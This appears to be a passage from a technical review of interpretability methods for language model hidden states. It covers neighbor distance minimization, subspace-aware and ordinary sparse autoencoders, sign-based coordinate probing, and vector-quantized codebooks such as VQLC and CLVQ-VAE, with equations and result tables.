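Mutual exclusion is one candidate. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't also be "under". Huang and Hahn call a set of mutually exclusive features a feature group. Features in the same group can share a subspace in superposition with little loss of information, like the three cities in the triangle. Superposing features from different groups loses more information, because they can occur together. Training should therefore push different groups into orthogonal subspaces.

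This happens in the toy model of superposition, which Huang and Hahn trained with 12 dimensions and 40 features in two groups of 20. Each group had one active feature in 75% of inputs and none in the rest. Features from different groups always ended up orthogonal, and each group took up five dimensions. The separation weakened when each group was active only 25% of the time, since the groups then rarely occurred together. It also failed when the model had too few dimensions. With four groups in ten dimensions, the two larger groups ended up superposed.

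Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found a similar separation in small transformers. They generated training sequences from five hidden processes that run side by side. At each step every process emits a symbol, and each combination of five symbols has its own token, one of 432. Nothing in a token's number shows that it has parts. To predict the next token well, the model has to track what the sequence so far implies about each process, which takes three numbers per process. It could do this in two ways:

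- A joint representation tracks every combination. That takes $3^5 = 243$ numbers, or 242 dimensions, because the numbers have to sum to one.
- A factored representation tracks each process separately, in $5 \times 2 = 10$ dimensions.

The factored version loses no information as long as the processes are independent given the tokens. By the end of training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance in the hidden states. The subspaces of the five processes had 14 dimensions counted separately and 12 counted together, so they were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. The main model was 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint version, but a model with 480 dimensions also learned the factored version.

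A harder test replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, so beliefs about the five processes come to depend on one another, and a factored model predicts worse than a joint one. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that with 20% noise, but later expanded with more. This suggests that training favors factored representations even when they predict worse, at least early in training. But these are tiny models, and their data was built from separate factors. Shai and colleagues also found each subspace by varying one known process at a time, which requires knowing the factors in advance.

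### Why the data alone cannot settle it

Even if separate subspaces exist, the hidden states may not reveal them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions. Take any set of independent factors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ with $d > 1$ and density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ exist for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

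$$\frac{\partial f_i(z)}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } z.$$

Every new factor then depends on every old one. If some function $g$ produces the data from $z$, then $g \circ f^{-1}$ produces the same data from $f(z)$, so no amount of data can distinguish the two descriptions.

The simplest case is two independent Gaussian factors with equal variance. Their scaled sum and difference, $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, are also independent Gaussians with that variance, so these properties can't distinguish the rotated factors from the originals. For other distributions, one can first transform each factor into a Gaussian, then rotate and invert the transformation.

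The theorem lets $f$ be any function, but assumptions about $f$ and the factors can make recovery possible. For example, if the mixing is linear and at most one factor is Gaussian, a standard statistical method, independent component analysis, can recover independent factors up to their order and scale. The methods in this section make similar assumptions. Neighbor distance minimization assumes that a rotation is enough and that the right rotation gives blocks whose values bunch together, as they do for feature groups. Subspace-aware SAEs assume that each hidden state is a sum of a few active features, each within its own small subspace. The simplest proposal assumes that the model's own coordinates are already the right ones.

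### Neighbor distance minimization

Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) is Huang and Hahn's method for finding feature groups. In the example of the three cities, we can add a third axis to the plane for tense, with past in one direction and present in the other. Each hidden state is then the sum of one city vector and one tense vector, with varying strengths. The correct split separates the plane from the tense axis, so the states lie on three rays in the plane and on a line along the axis. With $N$ points on lines, the typical distance to the nearest neighbor shrinks like $1/N$. If a split instead pairs one axis of the plane with the tense axis, the points fill an area, and the distance shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{N}$. For 10,000 points, that is very roughly 0.01 instead of 0.0001. NDM therefore looks for the split with the smallest neighbor distances.

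The method turns this into a training procedure:

1. Rotate every hidden state with an orthogonal matrix $R$, which starts as the identity, and cut the result $\hat h = Rh$ into equal blocks. In GPT-2 Small, each block starts with 32 dimensions.
2. For each hidden state $n$ and each block $s$, find the other hidden state $n^*$ that is closest in that block alone. The same state usually has different neighbors in different blocks.
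3. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to shrink these distances, keeping it orthogonal:
$$\min_R \; \frac1N \sum_{s}\sum_{n} \big\|\hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\big\| \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I.$$
4. Every few thousand steps, estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, meaning how much the contents of one reveal about the other. Divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions, and merge pairs that score above a threshold.
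5. Stop when no pair scores above the threshold.

A rotation preserves lengths, so $R$ can't reduce the distances by shrinking the vectors. Merging is necessary because nobody knows in advance how large the subspaces are. If a group needs 64 dimensions, two blocks of 32 will each hold part of it and stay dependent whatever rotation $R$ is.

Feature groups may not exist so neatly in a real model. Huang and Hahn therefore give a second justification, based on total correlation, which extends mutual information from two variables to many:

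$$C = \sum_s H\big(\hat h^{(s)}\big) - H\big(\hat h\big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, and $C$ is zero when the blocks are independent. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole state, so lowering the entropies of the blocks lowers $C$. Close neighbors indicate low entropy, so the training objective is loosely related to lowering $C$. The standard entropy estimator multiplies the average logarithm of the distance by the block's dimension, while NDM uses neither the logarithm nor the factor. Huang and Hahn call the interpretation heuristic, but they found that the estimated mutual information between blocks fell considerably during training, as expected. If the hidden states were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, every rotation would give the same loss and NDM would learn nothing, as the impossibility theorem requires.

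On the toy model with two groups, NDM merged six two-dimensional blocks into two six-dimensional blocks, each of which depended almost entirely on one group. In a version with four groups, the normalised mutual information was about 0.5 for the two pairs of blocks that belonged together and under 0.03 for every other pair, so it was clear which blocks to merge. With 160 or 400 features, the result was close but imperfect because the optimisation got stuck with a few blocks still mixed. Even in the small cases, Huang and Hahn had to scramble poorly separated pairs of blocks during training and relearn them, which did not help on language models.

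### How NDM did on GPT-2 Small

A language model has no list of true features to compare with, so Huang and Hahn used factors that earlier work had traced through GPT-2 Small. Four of their five tests use the sentences about Mary and John. These tests cover the previous token at layer 4, the position of the repeated name at layers 6 and 8, and the repeated name itself at layer 8. The fifth test uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32, and changes the starting year to 1701.

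For each test, they swapped one block at a time and measured how much the output changed. If the factor lies in a single subspace, one block should account for nearly all of the effect. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. With $\Delta_s$ the effect of block $s$ and $S$ the number of blocks,

$$G = \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{t} |\Delta_{s} - \Delta_{t}|}{2S\sum_s \Delta_s}.$$

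An even spread gives 0, and a single effective block gives $(S-1)/S$. One huge block that contained everything would also score well. They therefore calculated the coefficient three times, using the raw effect, the effect per dimension and the effect per unit of variance, and averaged the results:

| How the space is split | Mean Gini |
|---|---|
| Unrotated coordinates | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
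| PCA, largest-variance directions in the largest blocks | 0.32 |
| PCA, largest-variance directions in the smallest blocks | 0.38 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.71 |

Huang and Hahn consider scores above 0.6 satisfactory. In the test with years, swapping one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, while swapping the next most effective block lowered it by 5. Information about the previous token was even more concentrated, with a raw score of 0.89 out of a possible 0.91 for 11 blocks. The weakest results were in layer 8, where the repeated name had a raw score of 0.50 and the score for its position fell to 0.38 per unit of variance.

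The scores for NDM and for the SAE clusters are each the best from a search over settings on the same five tests, so both are somewhat inflated. The gap between them is probably still real, because the 24 NDM settings averaged 0.63 and the 13 SAE settings 0.45, and 22 of the NDM settings beat the best SAE score. With the same settings, taking hidden states from OpenWebText, a corpus similar to GPT-2's training data, instead of MiniPile lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.61. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile works better because it is more diverse.

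A high Gini coefficient shows that a factor sits mostly in one block, but that block may also contain other factors. To find out what each block contained, Huang and Hahn took about 1.2 million hidden states from GPT-2, searched each block for states that pointed in nearly the same direction, and read the texts that produced them. Of the 11 blocks at layer 4, one held the previous token, one the position in the text, one the topic, and one whether a word had occurred before. Five held slightly different versions of the current token and its immediate context. Huang and Hahn could not interpret the other two.

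The blocks therefore did not match the factors one to one, and some changed meaning with the input. The repetition block indicated repetition when a fairly rare word recurred, but otherwise it encoded the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the repetition signal may overwrite a default value, or that NDM mixed two subspaces. They also point out that starting from 32-dimensional blocks prevents NDM from finding smaller subspaces, and a factor such as sentiment may need only a few dimensions.

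### Context and stored knowledge in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two larger models without such detailed maps of their workings. They used prompts that set the context against what the model has learned. One begins with the false statement that Max Planck's Nobel Prize was for literature. It ends with an unfinished sentence that names Planck again and breaks off just before the field of his prize. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics". Two altered prompts supply the values to swap in:

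- The first replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name. The model has no stored knowledge of this person, but it can still copy from the context.
- The second replaces only the first mention. The statement about literature then concerns somebody else, and only stored knowledge remains.

Qwen gave the context answer about 60% of the time on the unaltered prompts. Swapping in one block of 256 dimensions (out of 1,536) from the first altered prompt raised this to 100%, as much as swapping the entire hidden state. Swapping in the same block from the second prompt had no effect. Another block, of 64 dimensions, affected only the use of context. Some of Gemma's blocks also affected only one mechanism. Under the unrotated, random and PCA splits, blocks that affected one mechanism usually affected the other too.

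This is good evidence of two separable routes at these layers, but weaker evidence about what the blocks contain. Huang and Hahn describe the blocks as *mediating* the two mechanisms because a block might hold something that supports them, such as the person's identity or the fact that the name occurs twice. They chose one middle layer per model and the best of several settings. They note that the current token could affect both mechanisms in an early layer, and that the model may already have resolved the conflict in a late one.

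They used RAVEL's Nobel laureates for these prompts but did not try to separate RAVEL's attributes. A city's country largely determines its continent, so the two have high mutual information, and NDM might merge their blocks. This is a basic limit of methods that look for independence. Changing the continent without changing the country would require labels, even if the model stored the two separately.

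### Sparse autoencoders with blocks

NDM divides the hidden state into about a dozen large blocks that together cover the space without overlapping. SAEs instead use tens of thousands of single directions that overlap. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proposes a method between the two, called SASA, which keeps the SAE's large, overlapping dictionary but makes each entry a small block of directions.

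Their reason is that ordinary SAEs break up features with more than one dimension. Months, for example, lie on a ring in Mistral-7B, and a ring needs a plane. Two directions can describe every point in that plane, provided both may be active at once. If only one may be active, the SAE has to cover the ring with many separate directions. To get within 10% of the radius everywhere takes 16 lines. In general, for a feature of dimension $d$ and length $t$, with at most $k < d$ active directions and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number of directions grows at least in proportion to

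$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}.$$

Most SAEs allow dozens of active features per token, so a simple ring need not exceed this budget. Even then, the usual sparsity penalty causes fragmentation, because it grows with the sum of the coefficients and a point halfway between two axes needs two of them. For example, suppose the point is (0.71, 0.71) and the loss is $\tfrac12\|h-\hat h\|^2 + 0.1\sum_i |a_i|$. With the two axes as the dictionary, the best coefficients are 0.61 each and the loss is 0.131. With an extra direction along the diagonal, the point needs only one coefficient of 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.095. Learning the diagonal therefore lowers the loss even though the two axes can already express every point on it.

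SASA removes this incentive by applying sparsity to whole blocks. Block $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ and a decoder $D_k$. The method computes $E_k h$ for every block, keeps the $s$ blocks where this vector is longest, and adds up their decoded contributions:

$$\hat h = \sum_{k \in \text{top } s} D_k E_k h, \qquad \text{loss} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_*.$$

Using more coordinates within an active block adds no penalty. The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $D_kE_k$. It shrinks unneeded dimensions in a block, so a six-dimensional block can still represent a feature with one or two dimensions. In the idealised case of a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, every optimal solution puts the entire feature into one block. Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether training finds the right blocks when several features overlap.

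The main comparison used SASA trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, with 4,096 blocks of six directions and 20 active blocks per token. The ordinary SAEs had the same number of directions (24,576) and active coordinates, and were trained on the same text. Several measures concern absorption, in which the main features for a concept stay weak or inactive and other features represent it instead.

| Measure (GPT-2 Small) | SASA | Best ordinary SAE |
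|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality with the reconstructed state | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Full absorption, first letter of a word | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten families such as weekdays and colors | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Telling which member of a family is present | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The fourth row is the fairest comparison of the two designs because it allows each method at most six directions per family. Mean family absorption slightly favors SASA because it compares a whole block with single SAE features. SASA's family absorption depends heavily on block size, and with blocks of two it rose to 43.4%, close to the ordinary SAEs. One drawback, shown in the last row, is that a block representing several related values is harder to sum up in one description.

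The blocks also work for steering. In Mistral-7B, adding a vector from the month block raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%, while a random vector of the same length gave 5.9%. This test doesn't show what else changed, which matters because one GPT-2 block responds to days, months, years and seasons alike. Using blocks has not removed fragmentation either. For Mistral, Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 ordinary SAE features and 8 SASA blocks that responded to month names, but each block has eight directions, so the blocks still span 64 directions in total. The blocks are better organized, however, because one of them contains the whole ring of months in calendar order.

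### Whether ordinary SAEs capture curved features

The proof about the sparsity penalty doesn't cover newer SAEs, many of which keep a fixed number of the strongest features instead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined five types of SAE, old and new, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. A concept manifold is a curved surface of few dimensions on which a concept's values lie, such as a ring for weekdays or a curve for temperatures. These shapes affect the model's behavior. Moving the hidden state gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's predictions smoothly.

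They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- *Capture*: a small, fixed set of features spans the subspace around the shape, and the same features are active everywhere on it.
- *Shattering*: different features cover different stretches, with almost no overlap.
- *Dilution*: many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small set accounts for the whole.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised decoder achieves capture if reconstruction is good, the dictionary contains directions that span the right subspace, and the dictionary's directions overlap little. They trained SAEs on synthetic mixtures of circles, spheres, spirals and other known shapes. Capture was best with about four active features per input, since the shapes shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

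In Llama, all the SAEs were in the diluted regime. Bhalla and colleagues picked the features that best reconstructed each shape, one at a time, and the reconstruction kept improving well after they had picked more features than the number of dimensions the shape occupies. On the curve for years, most SAEs had some features that activated for years ending in a particular digit and others that activated for a particular decade. Someone looking at only one of these features would not guess that it belongs to a curve.

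The shapes are still there in the SAE's output, and one can try to reassemble them by grouping features afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, borrowed from physics. Let $s_i = 1$ if feature $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i b_i s_i\Big).$$

The $b_i$ account for how often each feature is active overall, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct tie between two features. Ties are positive within a captured shape, because its features are active together, and negative within a shattered one, because its features exclude one another. Strong ties of either sign indicate a group. Grouping features this way recovered known shapes such as temperature and color without labels, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround. Many features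 take part in more than one shape, which makes the ties less clear.

They also compared ways of measuring which features belong together. The Ising ties and a simple count of joint activity recovered the groups, but the angle between feature directions did not. The comparison used only nine features from three shapes. Huang and Hahn's SAE baseline in the NDM results grouped features by this same angle, so some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.71 may come from the grouping rather than from the SAE itself.

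### Whether the unrotated coordinates suffice

All the methods described so far learn new directions. In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla argues that this is mostly unnecessary because the individual coordinates of a hidden state already encode its content. Each coordinate's sign is supposed to indicate what the state represents, and its size is supposed to indicate how confidently.

The method runs each token in the vocabulary through the model separately. For a category such as animals, it takes 50 example tokens and finds the coordinates whose signs differ most between the examples and the rest of the vocabulary. It records the usual sign $\pi_d$ of each selected coordinate $d$ among the examples, and scores a new token by the share of signs that match. Across 175 categories and four language models, the average AUC was 0.975 to 0.993. (AUC is the chance that a random member of the category scores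 above a random non-member.) A trained linear probe scored only 0.018 higher. On Gemma 3-4B, the method scored 0.952, compared with 0.824 for the best single SAE feature and 0.958 for a trained combination of 20 SAE features. The test used isolated tokens, which are unlike the running text SAEs are trained on.

These results show that the categories are easy to read, but not that the coordinates separate them. The best single coordinate for a category had an average AUC of only about 0.77 to 0.84, and the high scores come from adding up many coordinates. The count is equivalent to $\sum_d \pi_d\,\mathrm{sign}(h_d)$, a linear probe on the signs whose direction is spread over many axes. It is also unclear whether the model's own axes matter. If two vectors form an angle $\theta$, their signs along a random direction differ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so counting matching signs compares vectors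 reasonably well in almost any rotated basis. Randomly rotating the hidden states before taking signs would test whether the axes matter. Controls with random signs, random example tokens and untrained models don't test this.

The 175 categories also depend on chosen examples, so they aren't unsupervised in the sense of NDM. A second experiment uses no chosen examples. It starts from a random token, finds the 20 tokens with the most similar signs, and keeps the coordinates on which they all agree. All 1,500 random starts produced a "feature" by this criterion, so producing one is little evidence of real structure in the hidden states. However, Nalagatla reports that the tokens in a sample of features usually had related meanings or sounds.

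Nalagatla's main evidence for independence is that the signs of two coordinates share less than 0.006 bits of mutual information on average. But a factor can be spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates that are nearly independent in pairs. In Qwen 3.5-4B, the features from random starts each used about 900 of the 2,560 coordinates, and any two features shared about 35% of their coordinates, as expected by chance for sets of that size.

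The overlap affects edits to the state. Flipping the signs of a category's coordinates near the end of the model made its words much less likely, but only when the flip covered at least 200 to 500 coordinates. Flipping an unrelated category's coordinates also did damage, which disappeared only after Nalagatla excluded the shared coordinates. The coordinates are therefore readable, but the sets that represent different categories are entangled.

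NDM's baseline supports the same conclusion. On GPT-2 Small, the unrotated coordinates had a mean Gini of 0.21, no better than a random rotation. This doesn't contradict Nalagatla's result, which comes from different models and measures whether a category is readable, not whether the effect of a swap falls in one block. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, Huang and Hahn found that cutting the unrotated state into blocks already gave many nearly independent ones, which fits *Bag of Dims* better. Even there, before NDM's rotation, the blocks that affected the use of context tended to affect the use of stored knowledge too.

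## Learning a codebook on a frozen model's hidden states

Rotations, blocks and SAEs describe a hidden state with continuous numbers, while a codebook describes it with entries from a finite list. Researchers can learn this list from a frozen model's saved hidden states. Unlike in Codebook Features, the model never computes with the codes, so its behavior stays the same.

### How vector quantization works

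The usual recipe is the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, developed for images, speech and video. Applied to hidden states, it has an encoder $E$, a codebook of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, and a decoder $D$:

$$z = E(h), \qquad k = \arg\min_j \|z - e_j\|^2, \qquad \hat h = D(e_k).$$

The encoder maps the hidden state to a vector $z$, the lookup finds the code nearest to $z$, and the decoder estimates the hidden state from that code alone.

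Take a code space with two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate is positive for French and negative for English, and the second is positive for past tense and negative for present. For the encoder output $z = (0.8, 0.3)$, the lookup goes like this:

| Code | What it stands for | Squared distance from (0.8, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | French, past | 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.53 |
| (1, −1) | French, present | 0.04 + 1.69 = 1.73 |
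| (−1, 1) | English, past | 3.24 + 0.49 = 3.73 |
| (−1, −1) | English, present | 3.24 + 1.69 = 4.93 |

The nearest code is (1, 1), so the output no longer shows that this state was only weakly past.

The lookup has no useful gradient for training the encoder, because a small change in $z$ usually leaves the chosen code the same. The standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, uses the code on the forward pass, then copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output as if the lookup had left $z$ unchanged. In the example, it applies a gradient calculated at (1, 1) to a vector at (0.8, 0.3). The copied gradient is accurate only if the two vectors are close, which *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator* (2023) gives as the reason for a loss that pulls them together.

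The full loss has three terms:

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \|\mathrm{sg}(z) - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}(e_k)\|^2.$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the vector inside it as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which trains the encoder and decoder. The copied gradient bypasses the codes, so the second term, the codebook loss, trains them by moving the code towards $z$. The last term, the commitment loss, moves $z$ towards the code, because otherwise the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes can follow. In the example, both squared distances are 0.53, but the codebook loss moves only (1, 1) and the commitment loss moves only (0.8, 0.3).

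Many later systems drop the codebook loss and set each code to a running average of the vectors nearest to it, much as K-Means clustering does. If the current batch has $n_k$ such vectors, the update is

$$N_k \leftarrow \gamma N_k + (1-\gamma)\,n_k, \qquad m_k \leftarrow \gamma m_k + (1-\gamma)\sum z, \qquad e_k = \frac{m_k}{N_k},$$

with $\gamma$ typically 0.99. Suppose the code (1, 1) has $N_k = 100$, and the batch contains 100 nearby vectors with an average of (0.8, 0.3). The code then moves 1% of the way to that average, to (0.998, 0.993).

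### Dead codes and their repair

If a code is never the nearest code to any vector, no new vectors enter its average. $N_k$ and $m_k$ then shrink by the same factor, so the code stays where it is while the codes in use keep moving closer to the data. In *Fast Decoding in Sequence Models Using Discrete Latent Variables*, Kaiser, Roy and colleagues (2018) call the outcome index collapse, where only a few entries of a large codebook ever get trained.

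Raising the weight of the commitment loss, $\beta$, can make this worse. Van den Oord and colleagues saw little difference between values from 0.1 to 2.0. But in *Learning an Artificial Language for Knowledge-Sharing in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2022) put a codebook between the encoder and decoder of a translation model and found that raising the weight caused index collapse.

The simplest repair is to move a dead code to where it will be useful. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) move any code that has gone 100 training steps without being assigned a vector to one of the vectors that the current codebook represents worst. They also try to prevent dead codes with farthest-first initialization, which places the first code at the encoder output farthest from the average and each later code at the output farthest from all the codes chosen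 so far. This spreads the codes out but favors outliers. It beat random starting positions in three of four tests and lost in the fourth.

### VQLC

Yu and colleagues call their method VQLC, for vector quantized latent concepts. Its encoder adds a small non-linear correction $r(h)$ to a linear map:

$$z = \mathrm{LN}\big(W h + b + r(h)\big).$$

LN is layer normalization, which puts the result on a standard scale, and $r$ is an MLP with only 128 hidden units. This design is meant to reshape the states enough to cluster well without moving them far from the model's own space. The decoder is similar. After training, the method assigns every saved token to one of 400 codes. A concept is the set of tokens that share a code, together with the average $v$ of their encoder outputs.

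Yu and colleagues compared VQLC with K-Means and with hierarchical clustering, which starts from single tokens and keeps merging the most similar groups. They tested all 12 combinations of four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) and three tasks (the sentiment of movie reviews, the toxicity of comments and the topic of news articles), using the last layer of each model.

VQLC's clearest advantage is its low memory use. On 500,000 tokens it needed 2.54 GB, compared with 17.52 GB for K-Means. Hierarchical clustering needed 229 GB for 200,000 tokens and failed on larger sets. VQLC uses less memory because it processes tokens in small batches. K-Means can also run in batches, so the saving probably comes from batching rather than vector quantization. VQLC was slightly slower than K-Means, taking about nine minutes instead of seven.

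To check whether the model relies on a concept, Yu and colleagues remove the concept's direction from the hidden state that determines the prediction,

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

and measure how much the model's confidence changes. They call this faithfulness. VQLC caused the largest change in 7 of the 12 settings, including five of the six with Llama and Qwen. Many of the margins were small. With Qwen on toxic comments, for example, the change was 0.168 for VQLC and 0.167 for hierarchical clustering.

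Three language models then ranked the methods by how well each concept explained the prediction. VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of the 12 settings, but in none of the three with Llama, although those are settings where it had the highest faithfulness:

| Llama-2-7B | Confidence change: VQLC | K-Means | Hierarchical | Average rank: VQLC | K-Means | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
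| News topics | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 2.08 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| Movie reviews | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 2.03 | 2.26 | 1.66 |
| Toxic comments | 0.123 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 1.63 | 2.80 | 1.58 |

A lower rank is better. The judges had low agreement on the news topics, so that row should count for less. Still, the two measures evidently capture different things.

### What projecting out a concept measures

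Part of the reason may be that the projection removes more than one factor. In the earlier example, the state (0.8, 0.3) has the code (1, 1). If $v$ is also (1, 1), projecting it out leaves (0.25, −0.25). This weakens French from 0.8 to 0.25, flips the tense from past to present, and removes 83% of the state's squared length. The better a concept vector matches the whole state, the more of the state the projection removes, so a large change in confidence can mean that the code summarises the state well rather than that it isolates a single factor. K-Means centroids have the same problem.

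VQLC's concept vector is an average of encoder outputs, but the projection acts on the original hidden state. The two spaces have the same number of dimensions, and the encoder is designed to keep them similar, but no term in the loss forces a direction to mean the same thing in both.

The comparison with SAEs also depends on the method of removal. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison on two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B. When they built a concept vector from the tokens with the same strongest SAE feature, VQLC had the larger effect in all six settings. When they set each token's five strongest SAE features to zero, which is a more natural way to edit an SAE, the SAE had the larger effect in two of the six. Unlike RAVEL's Iso score, none of these tests measures whether other factors stayed the same.

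### Codes that must predict a higher layer

Much of the residual stream's content persists from layer to layer, so a codebook for a single layer may use its entries to encode information that just passes through that layer. To address this, *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLVQ-VAE, which encodes a lower layer's hidden states and uses the codes to predict the hidden states four layers higher, such as layer 12 from layer 8 in RoBERTa.

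The encoder mixes the original state with a transformed version,

$$z = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wh + b),$$

where training sets $\alpha$ but can't raise it above 0.5. To keep more codes in use, the method picks at random among the five nearest codes during training, with probabilities proportional to $\exp(-\|z-e_j\|^2/\tau)$. With $\tau = 1$, the state in the earlier example would go to "French, past" 74% of the time and to "French, present" 22% of the time. Even so, many codes stayed rare. For RoBERTa on movie reviews, a codebook with 400 entries had a perplexity of 139, meaning that its usage was as varied as that of 139 equally common codes. Tripling the codebook to 1,200 entries raised this only to 185.

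The decoder is a six-layer transformer that processes the whole text at once. It also has access to the encoder outputs from before the lookup, so information can reach it without passing through the codes. Garg and colleagues argue that this leaves the codes free for high-level concepts, because the continuous encoder outputs can carry the details. But with this bypass, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the codes contain what the next layers need.

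Their test of faithfulness takes the most important token in a text, finds its code, and projects that code out of the representation of the whole text. A probe trained on the original representations then predicts the label. These are its accuracies on movie reviews, in percent, where lower means a larger effect:

| Concept removed | RoBERTa | BERT | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
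| Hierarchical clustering | 63 | 78 | 78 | 67 |
| Single-layer codebook | 6 | 76 | 80 | 61 |
| Single-layer SAE, ten features | 22 | 74 | 91 | 86 |
| Cross-layer SAE, ten features | 44 | 47 | 91 | 87 |
| CLVQ-VAE | 6 | 53 | 79 | 61 |

Across all three tasks, CLVQ-VAE had the lowest accuracy in 5 of 12 settings, more than any other method. Predicting a higher layer seems to help, since CLVQ-VAE beat the single-layer codebook in 9 settings, although several margins were tiny.

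The 6% for RoBERTa means that sentiment is still readable after the projection, but with its sign flipped, like the tense in the two-dimensional example. Reviews are either positive or negative, so a probe without any information would be right about half the time. Reversing the answers of a probe that is right 6% of the time would make it right 94% of the time.

Garg and colleagues also removed random directions as a control. This control is weak because a random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions contains on average about 0.1% of a state's squared length, so removing it barely changes the state. For a better control, they removed a different code used elsewhere in the data. Removing the token's own code did more damage in eight of the nine settings they tested, which is decent evidence that the effect depends on the particular code.

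People could also make sense of the codes. Fourteen annotators saw only a word cloud of the tokens that shared a code with a review's most important word, and guessed which sentiment the model had predicted for the review. They were right 78% of the time with CLVQ-VAE and 54% with hierarchical clustering. The study covered 19 reviews and did not include the single-layer codebook or the SAEs. Four language models rated CLVQ-VAE's concepts only slightly higher, with an average of 1.89 against 1.68 for clustering and a standard deviation of nearly 0.9.

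### What one code per token cannot express

In one example from CLVQ-VAE, the word "entertainment" went to code 137 in negative reviews and code 73 in positive ones. Of the tokens assigned to code 137, 91% came from negative reviews, while 97% of those assigned to code 73 came from positive reviews. Garg and colleagues take this as evidence that codes represent concepts rather than words. But each code seems to combine a type of word with a sentiment, which is a problem if the goal is to separate those factors.

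The four codes for language and tense work the same way. Changing the tense means replacing the code "French, past" with "French, present". Their positions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), show that the two codes share a language, but their index numbers don't. In a real codebook, someone would have to work out from example texts which codes differ only in tense, and there may be no such pair.

As the number of factors grows, their combinations can outnumber the codes. Nine binary factors have 512 combinations, so a codebook with 400 entries can't give each combination its own code, even if it uses every entry. Training then keeps the distinctions that most reduce reconstruction error. A factor that causes little variation in the hidden state can be lost from the codes, even if it strongly affects the output.

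SAE features give a rough idea of how many combinations occur in practice. Yu and colleagues listed the five strongest SAE features for each token in the news data with Qwen3.5-2B and found 176,251 different sets. VQLC used 399 codes on the same data. Many of the SAE sets probably differ in ways that hardly matter, and most were too rare to describe new texts. Only 9% of the test examples had a set that had occurred before, while 89% had a known VQLC code. A single code is therefore a convenient label for a token, but it leaves out most of what varies.

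### Splitting the vector into segments

A natural remedy is to use several codes per token. Cut the vector into $U$ segments and give each segment its own codebook of $K$ codes. Each segment can take any of $K$ values whatever the others do, so the number of possible combinations is

$$\underbrace{K \times K \times \dots \times K}_{U} = K^U.$$

With 8 segments and 256 codes each, there are $256^8$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible combinations. Each code is only one segment long, so storing all of them takes only as many numbers as storing 256 full-length codes. This technique is called product quantization, and *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model that uses it. The model averages the hidden states of several neighboring tokens, represents the average with segmented codes, and learns to predict the next such average.

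In the example of language and tense, two segments, each with the codes 1 and −1, produce all four combinations. Changing the tense then requires changing only the second code, as it should when the factors are separate.

It works only because the cut happens to fall between the factors. Suppose that the model instead stores language along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and tense along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The same four combinations then have these positions:

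| | Past | Present |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1.41, 0) | (0, 1.41) |
| English | (0, −1.41) | (−1.41, 0) |

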